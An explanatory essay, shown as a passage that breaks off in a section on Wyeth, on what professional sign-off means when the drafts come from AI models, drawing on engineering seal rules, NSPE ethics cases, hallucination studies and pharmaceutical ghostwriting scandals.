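# Accountability for Signing Off on AI-Drafted Work

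## What a signature on someone else's draft asserts

Sign-off, or attestation, means putting one's name, seal or approval on work so that others may rely on it. Engineers seal drawings, lawyers sign briefs and researchers put their names on papers, often working from drafts that someone else wrote. In the past few years, more of these drafts have come from AI models.

In an invented but ordinary case, a house buyer asks a small firm of surveyors for a report on a property. A trainee walks round the house, types up some notes and gives them to an AI model, which returns a tidy twelve-page report. According to page nine, a heating engineer serviced the boiler in March. The trainee's notes contain nothing about a service, and none took place. The firm's senior surveyor, who had no part in the job, opens the report at the last page, signs it and sends it to the buyer. The buyer sees no need to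 pay for a separate boiler inspection. In November the boiler fails, the buyer complains, and the surveyor pays for a new one.

The sentence about the boiler is a hallucination, the usual term for plausible but false content from an AI model. The best-known kind is a made-up court case.

### Four assertions

The buyer could have taken the surveyor's signature to mean any of four things.

| Assertion | What makes it true | In the surveyor's case |
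|---|---|---|
| I directed this work | The signer made or supervised the decisions in it and could have changed them | The surveyor had no part in the job |
| I have read it | The signer went through the whole text | The surveyor saw the last page |
| I have checked it | The signer compared the content with something outside it | The surveyor compared nothing |
| I will answer for it | The signer explains the work and bears the consequences if it is wrong | The surveyor paid for the boiler |

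The surveyor did answer for the report, without having directed, read or checked it. Answering for work is a promise to take responsibility for it from then on, and anyone who can sign and pay any damages can make that promise. Signing cannot make it true that the signer directed, read or checked the work beforehand.

Careful reading is easily confused with verification, which from here on means checking the content of the work against something outside it, such as a source, a calculation, a test or a site. Even if the surveyor had read all twelve pages carefully, they would probably still have missed the problem with the boiler sentence, because nothing on page nine looks wrong. To catch it, they would have needed to check the trainee's notes or a service record, or telephone the seller.

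People whose own customers will hold them responsible for the result seem to understand this readily. Participants in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, described verification as a routine step before they used or shared AI-assisted work. Some switched between tools, some went to primary sources, and a partner in a law practice refused to rely on AI for current law without a way to confirm that it was up to date. These are self-reports, so they show what the participants thought they were obliged to do, not how often they did it.

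The last row in the table covers accountability, which means being the person or body that must explain the work and bear the consequences if it is wrong. *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (2026) makes much the same distinctions for science, separating who or what executed a piece of work, whether a human verified it, and who is responsible for it. According to the paper, delegating more of the thinking to a model does not transfer any of the responsibility.

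Professions combine the four assertions differently. In *What a PE Says with their Signature and Stamp* (2023), the US National Society of Professional Engineers says that an engineer who stamps a design states that it was prepared under the engineer's "responsible charge" (direct control and personal supervision), certifies that the work is competent, and accepts accountability for it. A lawyer who signs a court filing certifies an inquiry into its contents, and the headline of Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) gives one view of who must make that inquiry. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors holds humans responsible for reviewing AI-assisted content and ensuring its accuracy, and tells authors not to list an AI tool as an author. An ordinary office usually has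 no rule, so the sender and recipient each guess which of the four assertions the other has in mind.

The guesses often differ. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as moving work downstream to whoever received the document. One complained of colleagues who forward a polished draft in which "the confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics". Another was just as angry about drafts labelled for the recipient to verify. A sender who adds that label is honest about not having checked the draft, but leaves the checking to the person least likely to have the source material. The surveyor's client would have been in that position.

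### Preventing errors and assigning responsibility

Organisations ask for sign-off so that somebody competent can stop errors before the work goes out, and so that they know who is responsible if an error gets out anyway.

Organisations that use AI systems often rely on a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve the system's output before it takes effect. The term specifies the person's place in the process but not what they do there. Someone who approves work without the inquiry that approval implies is rubber-stamping, and an organisation chart does not show the difference between a rubber-stamper and a careful reviewer.

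Responsibility is much easier to observe than error prevention. The surveyors' firm can show that every report carries a name, that every complaint reached the right person and that the person paid. It could show all of this even if its reviewers never caught an error. To show that sign-off prevents errors, the firm would need its reviewers' detection rate, meaning the share of the errors in a draft that a reviewer finds. Calculating that rate requires knowing how many errors the drafts contained, which hardly any firm knows.

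*Ontario lawyer ordered to pay $31,150 after submitting AI-fabricated case law* (Wilson, 2026) reports a case in which the lawyer was rightly held responsible, but only after the invented cases had been submitted. Lawyers already know about such penalties, yet Law360's *Attys Can Curb AI Error Fallout With Candor, Accountability* reports that, nearly four years after the launch of ChatGPT, not a month passes without another attorney finding a hallucinated error in a court filing. These continuing errors are weaker evidence against penalties than they may seem, because nobody has counted the filings that lawyers corrected in time for fear of a sanction, and the number of AI-assisted filings has surely grown.

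The argument connecting the two purposes is deterrence, the idea that people who expect to be penalized for errors will look for them. It is reasonable and must sometimes be right, but it depends on signers thinking an error likely enough to be worth looking for, expecting that someone will trace it back to them, and having the time and skill to find it. The senior surveyor had the skill, but whether the surveyor had the time depends on how many reports were waiting.

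Prevention can also work when nobody is accountable. For example, software that compares each citation with a database will catch some invented ones. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that even a model that could verify its own output perfectly would settle only whether the output is correct, and that high-stakes work would still need a person who understands the content and accepts responsibility for its use. The need for such a person is open to doubt, since if the checking were perfect, an insurance policy might serve the client as well as a signature. But the paper also points out that a model checking itself misses the errors it makes consistently, so perfect checking is some way off.

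### Why AI drafts strain the practice

People have long signed drafts written by others, and this worked tolerably well partly because human drafts show where they are weak. A trainee who doesn't know when a boiler was last serviced leaves a gap, writes "apparently", or produces a clumsy sentence, and an experienced reviewer learns to stop at such places. An AI draft is fluent throughout, so an invented service date reads just like the correct living room measurements, and the reviewer has no cue for where to look.

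Scientific references give the best measurement of this, because a cited paper either exists or does not. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers to bibliographic databases. Some references failed to match even before language models, because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the team used that earlier failure rate as a baseline and counted only the excess. They estimate 146,932 invented references in 2025 across four collections of papers, based on data up to August and a projection for the rest of the year.

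The spread of invented references across papers matters more here than their total. On the preprint server arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references matched nothing rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the share in which half or more matched nothing rose by only 0.1 points. The typical affected paper therefore looks legitimate, with one or two false entries in a long list of true ones. Each of these papers went out under its authors' names, and later readers missed most of the false entries too. When Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 affected biology preprints into journals, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions, which suggests that the journals caught about 15%. The audit can't give a detection rate for authors because it doesn't include the references they removed before posting.

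An invented reference is also easier to catch than a real one that doesn't support the claim. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, had models answer difficult questions with citations, then fetched the cited documents to see whether they supported the answers. Often the source was real but did not contain what the model attributed to it. A reviewer who confirms only that the source exists will miss this error. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) makes a more general point about research software, that a passed check certifies the artefact checked, which may differ from the author's claim, and that no procedure can decide in every case whether the two match. It recommends that researchers record whether each claim is backed by a formal proof, a computation or no check at all.

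The volume of drafts also limits how much a signer can check. At 250 words a minute, a 10,000-word report takes forty minutes to read. A manager who receives twelve in a day has eight hours of reading and no time left to verify anything, and a model can produce all twelve in a morning. The same paper describes AI systems as producing research results faster than people can referee them. Hiring more reviewers helps less than one would hope because of what *HAIF* (2026), a proposed framework for teams that mix people and AI, calls the validation paradox: organisations bring in AI to relieve their most skilled staff, but need those same staff to check its output. *HAIF* adds that polished work receives less scrutiny when it needs more. This is plausible, but the paper asserts it as a premise, and settling it would take experiments.

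The last difficulty is that a model cannot vouch for what it drafts. When a senior surveyor signs a trainee's report, the senior can ask "did you see the service record?" of someone who remembers the visit and has a job to lose. In a well-run firm, the senior's signature rests on many smaller assurances from people like the trainee. *HAIF* states that an AI system cannot be held accountable in any meaningful organisational or legal sense, since nobody can dismiss it, fine it or put it under oath. Wilson quotes a remark to the effect that a language model writes with no feel for nuance, no judgment and no "moral compass". The claim about judgment is debatable, given what models now do, but a model certainly cannot testify under oath. The signer of an AI draft is therefore the first person in the chain able to vouch for the text, where formerly the signer was the last of several. In the example,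 the trainee could vouch for the notes, but nobody could vouch for the sentence about the boiler.

### How often the drafts are wrong in late 2026

Current models are very capable, and they make fewer things up than earlier models did. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI put Astra's hallucination rate at 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

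OpenAI changed those two percentages to 2% and 9.4% on the day of the launch and later changed them back. Two Stanford researchers complained to Forlini that the company had barely described the test, omitting even the number of items. The test appears to be the one in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which uses conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI chose these conversations because they tend to cause model errors. It expects far fewer errors in ordinary use, but the card's section on hallucinations gives no figure for how many fewer. Harder tests produce much higher rates. In February 2026, the best system that Fan and colleagues tried, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30% of cases on their questions about law, medicine, research and coding. Newer models have since replaced it, so that figure is best treated as historical.

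Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including the two in the title, real office tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee.

Errors remain, but as they get rarer, signers may become more likely to miss them. Suppose one factual statement in a hundred is wrong and the errors are independent. A report with forty statements then has about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). If a better model reduces the rate to one statement in a thousand, the chance falls to about one in twenty-five. This is much better for the client, but a conscientious signer now reads about two dozen sound reports for each faulty one. That can encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it.

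Penalties also deter less when fewer reports are faulty. Suppose the penalty is the Ontario lawyer's $31,150, and an error that gets out has a one-in-four chance of being traced to the signer. If one report in three is faulty, a check that finds every error saves the signer about $2,600 per report on average. If one in twenty-five is faulty, it saves about $310, which may be less than the check costs in professional time. All these inputs except the penalty are made up. The calculation also leaves out the signer's reputation and licence, which matter more than the money for many people, and any losses the client never recovers.

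## The engineer's seal and the rule of responsible charge

Engineers who sign off on work risk their licence as well as money, and their profession has defined in unusual detail what the signature means. The signature goes beside a seal, which shows the engineer's name and licence number. New York accepts embossed, rubber-stamped and electronic seals. Only licensed engineers may use a seal, and only in fields where they are competent. New York engineers must seal the plans they file with public officials, so a drawing often needs a seal before it can get a building permit.

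According to the New York State Education Department's *Guidelines for Professional Engineering Practice in New York State*, a seal and signature indicate that the engineer takes professional responsibility for the work and that, to the best of the engineer's knowledge and ability, it is accurate, meets the applicable codes and follows normal standards of practice. An engineer could honestly say all this about somebody else's design after checking it enough, but many US licensing rules require more.

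Each state licenses its own engineers. The state boards belong to the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which publishes model legislation for states to adopt. NCEES's *Model Law* (2023) defines a seal only as "a symbol, image, or list of information", without stating what the seal means. NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) proposes adding that the seal represents the professional as being in "responsible control" of the document. State rules often make that link already. When the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2024) revised its rule, it explained that engineers may not seal a plan unless they were in responsible charge of the work.

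### What responsible charge requires

The Model Law briefly defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision. NSPE, the engineers' professional society, goes further in its Position Statement 10-1778, which requires the engineer to be active in the process from conception to completion. The engineering decisions must be made by the engineer personally or by people under the engineer's direction and authority. An engineer who reviews drawings or documents after they are prepared, without having been involved in the design and development, does not meet its definition.

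A position statement is not binding by itself, but some state rules are about as strict. The Alabama Administrative Code requires the engineer in responsible charge to have made the technical decisions in the plans.

The best argument for such a rule is that a finished drawing shows the designer's choices but not the reasons for them. A reviewer can confirm that a beam will carry the load written beside it without learning that the designer forgot about snow or assumed clay where the site has sand. An engineer who helped set the loads and read the soil report knows what the drawing should contain before seeing it.

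NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which publishes opinions on anonymised cases but does not license engineers, applied the rule of responsible charge in Case 20-2. A public agency chose the repair method for each stretch of its underground utility lines and hired a firm to draw the plans. The firm's engineer was qualified to design the repairs and reviewed the drawings, but the agency never supplied the data on the condition of the lines. The agency asked the engineer to seal the drawings anyway. The Board concluded that doing so would be unethical and that the agency's own engineers should seal them. The right to seal came from making the decisions, not from drafting or reviewing the drawings. If an AI model makes the decisions in a design, no engineer has made them, so nobody can properly seal the plans.

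New York also lets engineers seal other people's work if they first write a thorough evaluation of it, which they must keep for at least six years. The evaluation has to cover the drawings, specifications and calculations, and name the codes and standards the engineer checked them against. The engineer corrects whatever is wrong or missing, and may then be as responsible for the whole design as if they had produced it themselves. The New York State Education Department gives examples such as mail-order house plans and the standard designs that a fast-food chain sends to its franchisees. The list is open-ended and does not mention AI, but house plans that a homeowner got from an AI model look a lot like plans bought by mail.

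The New York route leaves better evidence, because a written evaluation records the comparisons the engineer made, whereas involvement from conception to completion may leave little record. Its weakness is that it relies on the reviewer to notice what is absent. NSPE accepts something similar when one engineer takes over a project from another. The new engineer is told to review all the calculations, assemble a complete file and be able to endorse the design. So even under NSPE's stricter approach, an engineer who arrives late can qualify by redoing enough of the thinking.

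### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways collapsed in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, killing 114 people and injuring more than 200. The structural drawings bore the seal of Jack Gillum, the engineer of record. In the original design, each steel hanger rod ran from the ceiling through the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor walkway below it. The steel fabricator replaced each long rod with two shorter ones, one from the ceiling to the upper walkway and another from the upper walkway to the lower.

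The change doubled the load on the connection under the upper walkway's beam, though it looks minor on paper. If each walkway puts a load P on a hanger, the rod in the original design carried 2P at the top, but the nut under the beam held up only the upper walkway, a load of P. After the change, the lower walkway hung from the upper one, so the same connection had to hold 2P. Federal investigators found that even the original connection would have held only about 60% of the load that the city's building code required, and that the revised one could hold about 30%.

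The fabricator's drawings went to Gillum's firm, which returned them with its review stamp. Nobody at the firm had calculated the strength of the connection. Missouri's licensing board later revoked the licences of Gillum and his project engineer, Daniel Duncan, and a state appeals court upheld the revocations in 1988. The engineers had argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections. The court held that an engineer who seals plans may rely on others to do the work but remains responsible for it, regardless of custom. The duty is therefore nondelegable, like the duty lawyers have when they sign a brief.

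The seal let Missouri identify who was responsible, and two engineers lost their licences. But it did not prevent the error, which an ordinary calculation would have exposed. We cannot tell from one collapse how often the fear of losing a licence leads other engineers to do that calculation. The failure is still instructive for AI drafts, because the fatal detail reached the firm in a competent-looking drawing from a capable outsider, and the firm treated it as competent work.

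### Sealing a junior's work

Engineers have long sealed drawings that their juniors made. Two older opinions from the Board of Ethical Review are relevant to whether a model can simply take the junior's place.

In Case 86-2, NSPE's *Signing and Sealing Plans Not Prepared by Engineer*, the chief engineer of a large firm sealed plans by registered engineers who did not seal the work themselves, and sometimes plans by graduates without a licence. He found it impossible to review so many projects in detail, so he relied on his confidence in the staff he had hired. The Board found this unethical. As it recalled in NSPE's *Signing/Sealing Documents Following Company Reorganization*, the Board recognised that a chief engineer may be a manager who gives guidance and counsel. But it expected him to help establish the design concept and requirements, review the elements as the design developed, and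 be available for technical questions.

The decision caused considerable argument because it seemed to many engineers to condemn the way large firms normally worked. The Board partly relaxed its position in Case 90-6, which dealt with drawings from computer-aided design software. NSPE reports that the Board now held that engineers may seal plans they did not personally prepare as long as they check and review them "in some detail". They must also be competent, accept full responsibility, and carefully direct, control and review the work. The Board explained, in a passage NSPE quotes in a later case, that the Code of Ethics must not impose "an impossible or idealistic standard".

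These precedents do not fully support the argument. Engineers do not have to draw their own plans, but the Board did not accept confidence in the drafter as a substitute for review in either case. The chief engineer also had more reason to trust his drafters than most users have to trust a new AI tool, since he had chosen them himself and some were registered engineers.

In 1990 the Board relaxed its standard because busy firms were not meeting it, which suggests that the rule may not hold under pressure. AI will give the same firms many more drafts to review. If sealing after a quick look becomes the prevailing practice, little in the Board's reasoning in Case 90-6 would stop it from approving that too. The Missouri court, in a case involving 114 deaths, was less willing to defer to custom.

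### Case 24-2: a checked report and a glance at the plans

The Board considered AI drafts in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, one of five new cases that NSPE (2025) announced around September. Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, was preparing a report for a client on an organic compound of growing concern as a contaminant. The report included an analysis of groundwater data from a site that A had been observing for over a year. Engineer A was also preparing plans and specifications for the same client, for changes to the groundwater infrastructure at that site. The mentor who used to review A's drafts had recently retired, and A, who was not a confident writer, used AI to produce first drafts of both the report and the design documents.

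Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, searching to make sure the wording did not match existing text, and rephrasing some passages. A then sealed the report and sent it to the client, marked as a draft. The plans came from an AI drafting tool new to the market, which A had never used. A gave them a cursory review and adjusted some elements to suit the site. A did not tell the client about the use of AI in either case.

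The client found the report satisfactory apart from some grammar, but remarked that it read as if two people had written it and that the introduction was exceptionally polished. The plans had worse problems. The client found that dimensions were misaligned and that safety features required by local regulations were missing, and told A to revise the plans. Nothing had gone to construction, so the known consequences were rework and the client's lost time. But the client had to do the checking that an engineer's seal is supposed to make unnecessary.

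The Board judged the use of AI for the report partly ethical and partly unethical. It approved of A's competence and the checking, but objected that A had entered the client's private information into the software without permission and had not documented the required technical citations. It reasoned that uploading information to an "open-source" AI interface amounted to putting it in the public domain. That is doubtful as a general rule, since an engineer can run open-source software on an office computer without sending the data to anyone.

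The Board concluded that using an AI drafting tool for the plans was not unethical in itself, but that Engineer A had acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing and delivering the plans.

The Board's third conclusion was that A had no professional or ethical obligation to tell the client about the AI unless their contract required it. It only advised engineers to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role. This is hard to reconcile with its earlier statement that AI had fundamentally shaped both documents, "warranting disclosure" under the part of the Code about giving credit for engineering work. The conclusion is the safer guide to what the Board meant, because it answers the question the Board was asking. Credit is a weak reason to disclose, because a drafting tool cannot benefit from it. A better reason is that clients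 who know an unfamiliar tool drew the plans will know to check them carefully, although this also shifts some of the engineer's work to the client.

### Why did the report pass?

The Board quotes Position Statement 10-1778 in its criticism of the plans. The statement covers documents as well as drawings, and A also reviewed the report after an AI model had written it. The Board nevertheless held that the report remained under A's direction and control because A had reviewed it thoroughly.

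A's year at the site only partly resolves the difficulty. A was involved long before the draft existed and, having watched the groundwater for a year, would probably notice if the draft described a trend that never happened. This helps with the section on monitoring data. But it cannot explain the different results, because the plans were for the same site and A's year there did not save them. Watching a site also would not teach anyone how manufacturers make the compound, which the polished introduction partly covered. The Board bases its reasoning on A's competence and checking, and leaves out the year.

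A also gathered the source material and refined the prompts, which is a kind of direction. But A supplied the inputs for the plans as well.

The difference in what the two documents contained is more convincing. An account of a compound's manufacture and use consists mostly of factual statements, which an engineer can check against journals as well after the draft as before it. Plans consist of decisions about dimensions, materials and safety features, and anyone reviewing finished plans has to notice if a feature is missing. On this reading, engineers may check a model's statements afterwards but must take part in its design decisions. This fits both results and the purpose of the rule, but it is an interpretation, and the position statement contains no such exception. It would also be hard to apply to many real reports, since one that recommended how to clean up the groundwater would contain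 decisions too.

The Board did not have to decide whether an engineer may seal AI-drafted plans after taking no part in preparing them but checking them as carefully as A checked the report. The position statement does not allow this. Case 90-6 is a little more favourable, but still requires the engineer to have directed and controlled the work. New York might well allow it if a thorough written evaluation is on file.

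### How far a model resembles a junior

In Case 24-2, the Board compares responsible use of AI to directing an engineering intern. The engineer sets guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenges the recommendations, makes sure to understand the results, and accepts them only when satisfied that they meet professional standards.

By late 2026, this way of working suited models better than it had when the Board wrote. In *AI Can Draw Blueprints Now*, the architect Gallagher (2026) gave thirteen models his rough sketches of a simple house and an example set of drawings for another house, and asked them for a full set of construction drawings. After several written comments and two rounds of redlining (marking corrections on the drawings), the strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, produced a set that he judged good enough to obtain a building permit.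 Many of its mistakes resembled those of a talented but inexperienced person, and it responded to corrections as a human would.

This was one architect's judgement of one simple house, and he did not report submitting the drawings to a permit office. It is still a large change from the spring, when the strongest models could produce only crude, cartoonish drawings. Gallagher also came much closer to responsible charge than Engineer A did with the plans, because he settled the basic design in his sketches before the model drew anything and corrected the drawings as they developed.

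A supervisor's knowledge of the drafter carries over less well to AI models. NSPE lists trusting contributors' technical abilities without confirming them as a common pitfall of sealing. After three years with the same junior, an engineer knows which calculations to redo, but experience with a model goes out of date faster. Gallagher found that no model from before September could draw the floor plans without significant layout errors, and that Grok 4.7, one of the September models, was still generally weak. However, an engineer can test a model on fifty problems with known answers before giving it a real one, which is more testing than most juniors would accept. This partly makes up for the engineer's limited experience with the model, though less so on an unusual site.

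Juniors also visit the site and talk to the contractor, so they can learn things that were not in the brief. A model has what the engineer gives it and what it can look up. It may well point out a missing guardrail, but it has no licence to lose if it doesn't. Reviewing a junior's drawings also trains a future reviewer. The Board counts mentorship among the things that AI cannot replicate, and an office that reviews only AI-drafted work will eventually run short of qualified reviewers.

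Better models will make the rule of responsible charge harder to apply. Gallagher was deeply involved partly because the first draft needed so much correction. If a model produces sound plans at the first attempt, the engineer has little to do except review them afterwards. Taken literally, the position statement could then allow an engineer to seal a poor draft that had needed two rounds of correction but not a good one that had needed none. Boards can avoid this by counting a detailed brief, with the loads, constraints and safety requirements fixed in advance, as involvement in the design. They would then have to say how detailed the brief must be.

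### What licensing boards require now

NCEES adopted position statement 6.10, on AI, in 2025. Under the statement, engineers keep ultimate responsibility for decisions, must independently check AI output before using it, and should document the methods, data sources and assumptions behind it. The statement does not settle whether checking a finished design is enough, and it leaves specific rules to the member boards. One member board, the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors, sent the statement to its licensees in January 2026. Its letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), notes that the statement is not part of Idaho law or rule and reports a noticeable national increase in the use of AI to generate plans and technical analyses.

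The North Carolina state board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) are more specific. Under them, engineers should be directly involved in reviewing the work in progress as well as the final product, so a glance at finished plans, like Engineer A's, would fall well short. Engineers should also keep detailed records, including the model's inputs and outputs.

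The North Carolina guidelines set an unusually demanding requirement that the engineer be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. Engineers do not have to do every job twice, but in effect they may not seal engineering that they could not have done themselves. This limit is sensible for a house or a culvert. It will become awkward if models start to find designs that no engineer in the office would have found, because people can often verify a solution they could not have produced.

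PEGNL, which regulates engineers and geoscientists in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, puts more weight on verification and disclosure. Its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) requires members to verify AI-generated designs, calculations and reports independently, and to keep auditable records of the tool, its version, its role and the validation steps. Where members cannot inspect a tool's internal logic, as with most language models, PEGNL expects closer human review. Members must also disclose AI use whenever it materially influences a deliverable, so an engineer in Engineer A's position would have had to tell the client.

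PEGNL also bars engineers from blaming the software for their results or using it as a defence in disciplinary proceedings. Its complaints committee will look for evidence of the checks that the member carried out, so engineers have a practical reason to record them at the time.

### Lent and stolen seals

As of early December 2026, no engineering board is publicly known to have disciplined anyone over an AI-drafted design, but boards publish their decisions in scattered places, so a case could have gone unnoticed. Lending a seal, the nearest existing offence, has a long history. NSPE describes a 1964 case in which a state health department had a written policy that assistant engineers should sign the district engineer's name on documents that engineer had never seen.

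In *Engineering Board Suspends Licenses After Finding Improper Use of Professional Seal*, Gilbert (2026) reports that an engineer in a US Virgin Islands case, Francisco Nadal, let Wayne Callwood put Nadal's seal on land surveys meant for official recording. Nadal had not prepared, supervised or reviewed the surveys, had no surveyor's licence and had not visited the properties. Callwood testified that a student had generated the seal on a computer, with Nadal's name misspelled, and that it was part of the boilerplate on all his surveys. He added that "everyone does it", a claim the board found unsupported. In January 2026 the board suspended both men's licences for six months and ordered an ethics course and a year's probation.

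The complainant, a surveyor with 58 years' experience, cared more about whether the surveys were accurate. He alleged that some property markers were far from their proper places. According to Gilbert, the complainant said the board had declined to rule on accuracy without a court determination. The board could therefore punish a false claim of supervision without deciding whether the work was good, and its order did not tell owners who had relied on the surveys where their boundaries were. By the same logic, a board could discipline an engineer who sealed AI-drafted plans without real involvement, even if the plans were sound.

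Sometimes a seal is used without the engineer's permission. The Oklahoma Attorney General's *Oklahoma State Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors 2026-14A* (2026) supports proposed fines of $20,000 each against a firm and its namesake over a permit application for a public bathing place. The application carried the apparently altered seal of an engineer who had left the firm nineteen months earlier. ENR's *Florida Board* describes a Florida case in which a son forged his engineer father's signature hundreds of times, with potential fines of $3.6 million. NCEES (2026) has set up a working group on fraudulent seals. Rules about responsible charge don't protect a client from a copied image of a seal unless someone contacts the engineer named on it.

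Discipline is also slow. The Virgin Islands complaint dates from May 2023 and the order from January 2026, 32 months later. The first models to draw plans of nearly permit quality came out in September 2026. If someone complained today about plans from one of these models, a board working at that pace would decide in the summer of 2029.

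## Guest authors on papers written by drug companies

Some medical researchers have lent out their names much as Francisco Nadal lent out his seal. A guest author, or honorary author, is someone named as an author who did not contribute enough to qualify. A ghostwriter is someone who wrote a substantial part of a work but is not named on it. Drug companies have often used the two together. The best evidence of how they did it comes from lawsuits, in which plaintiffs' lawyers obtained the companies' e-mails, drafts and invoices.

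According to *Ghostwriting* (2009), an editorial in *PLoS Medicine*, readers of a medical paper expect the named academics to have done the work and written it up using their own expertise. A professor's name also suggests independence, so doctors who know to discount a company's praise for its own drug have less reason to discount the same praise from a professor.

### The Vioxx papers

Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) from 1999 until September 2004, when it withdrew the drug because several studies had shown a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes. Joseph Ross and three colleagues searched the documents from the lawsuits that followed, found about 250 relevant ones, and published the results in the medical journal *JAMA* in April 2008.

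For clinical trials, Merck employees prepared the manuscript, sometimes with a medical publishing company, and then recruited academics, who were often listed as first or second author. For review articles, which summarise existing research, Merck's marketing staff planned the article, paid a publishing company to write it and recruited an academic, often as the only named author and with the offer of a fee.

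*Maker of Vioxx Is Accused of Deception* (Brown, 2008) reports that Merck paid Scientific Therapeutics Information to write eight reviews, and that the company sent an e-mail listing each one's "intended author", "intended journal" and delivery date. When a journal asked for changes to one review, the author forwarded the whole packet to the company for rewriting. Another contractor billed Merck $23,841 for a 20-page review for cardiologists when its authors were still "TBD".

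The most disputed example is a trial of whether Vioxx could delay Alzheimer's disease. A draft of the paper listed nine Merck employees and included the note "External author?". The published version listed three outside researchers first: Leon Thal, Steven Ferris and Louis Kirby. It was very similar to the draft, which Ross took as indirect evidence that the paper was essentially finished before they joined.

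Ross and colleagues also counted disclosures in 96 published articles that Merck had discussed internally with an outside author in mind. Of the 24 trial reports, 22 disclosed Merck's financial support. Only 36 of the 72 reviews disclosed either Merck's sponsorship or a payment to the author.

*JAMA* itself had published one of the papers. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *JAMA articles say Merck used Vioxx ghostwriters* (2008), its editor, Catherine DeAngelis, acknowledged that the journal had been duped in 2002 by a ghostwritten manuscript comparing Vioxx with two competing drugs.

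### Replies from Merck and the named authors

Merck said the charges were "false, misleading" or lacked context, according to American Medical News' *Studies suggest drugmaker skewed clinical trial reports* (2008). Peter Kim, president of its research laboratories, said that the outside authors had been intimately involved and that several of the *JAMA* researchers had been paid consultants to people suing Merck, which the journal had disclosed. James Fitzpatrick, a lawyer for Merck, told Brown that the company sometimes had an outside firm compile the literature and write a first draft, much as a professor might use a research assistant.

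Ferris said he had been paid to serve on a committee that reviewed the records of 195 patients diagnosed with Alzheimer's during the trial, and that the work had taken many hours. "Our names were not simply stuck on at the last minute," he told The Philadelphia Inquirer. Thal had died the year before. The blog post *No Denying the Haunting of the Medical Literature* (2008) quotes at length a letter to *JAMA* from Ferris, Kirby and a third researcher, Galasko. They wrote that Thal had helped conceive and design the study, that Kirby had enrolled 109 patients, and that all three named authors had reviewed the complete statistical report and helped revise the manuscript.

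According to the same letter, Merck's own authors wrote the first draft in August 2003, after discussing the results with Thal and Ferris, and Merck formally approached the three about authorship in September. This confirms that the draft came before the invitation. But if the letter is accurate, the three knew the trial well, and "guest author" seems unfair to Thal in particular. The arrangement still gave readers a false impression of who had written the paper.

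Other researchers had better grounds for complaint. Hawkey, who was named on four of the listed reviews, wrote that journals had invited the reviews independently and that his only contact with Merck was the usual request for sources. A writer for The Rheumatologist searched the document database and confirmed some of the ghostwriting, but found that the only document naming one implicated author was an unrelated grant request to a different company. The *JAMA* researchers had not asked the people they named for comment. So not all of the 96 articles were ghostwritten, and some of the reviews without a disclosure may have had nothing to disclose. The e-mails and invoices are much stronger evidence of ghostwriting than the number of articles.

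### Deaths in the Alzheimer's trial

In the same issue of *JAMA*, Psaty and Kronmal (2008) examined how Merck had reported deaths in two dementia trials, including the one that carried Thal's name. An internal Merck document from April 2001 listed 34 deaths among people assigned to Vioxx and 12 among those assigned to a placebo, with roughly 1,000 people in each group. That July, Merck reported 29 and 17 deaths to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The internal count included people who died after they stopped taking the pills, and the July count left out most of them.

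Fitzpatrick replied that the July figures already showed the disparity clearly and that Merck had told the FDA it was still collecting data. Merck supplied the full mortality data two years later, and journals published them in 2004 and 2005. Psaty thought that far fewer patients would have used the drug if the data had been published earlier.

Both pairs of numbers may be correct under their own definitions, so proofreading would not reveal a problem with either. Someone who joined as an author in September 2003 could compare the manuscript with the statistical report but could not have warned doctors in 2001. An outside expert would have been more useful earlier, on a data and safety monitoring board, which examines a trial's interim results and can stop the trial if patients are being harmed. This trial had no such board. A Merck spokesman said the company monitored safety itself because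 thousands of patients had already taken Vioxx in studies.

### Wyeth's production line

Wyeth, which sold the menopausal hormone treatments Premarin and Prempro, produced papers in much the same way. *The Haunting of Medical Journals* (Fugh-Berman, 2010) reconstructs the process using about 1,500 documents from litigation in which more than 14,000 plaintiffs brought claims over breast cancer. Fugh-Berman had earlier been a paid expert witness in that litigation.

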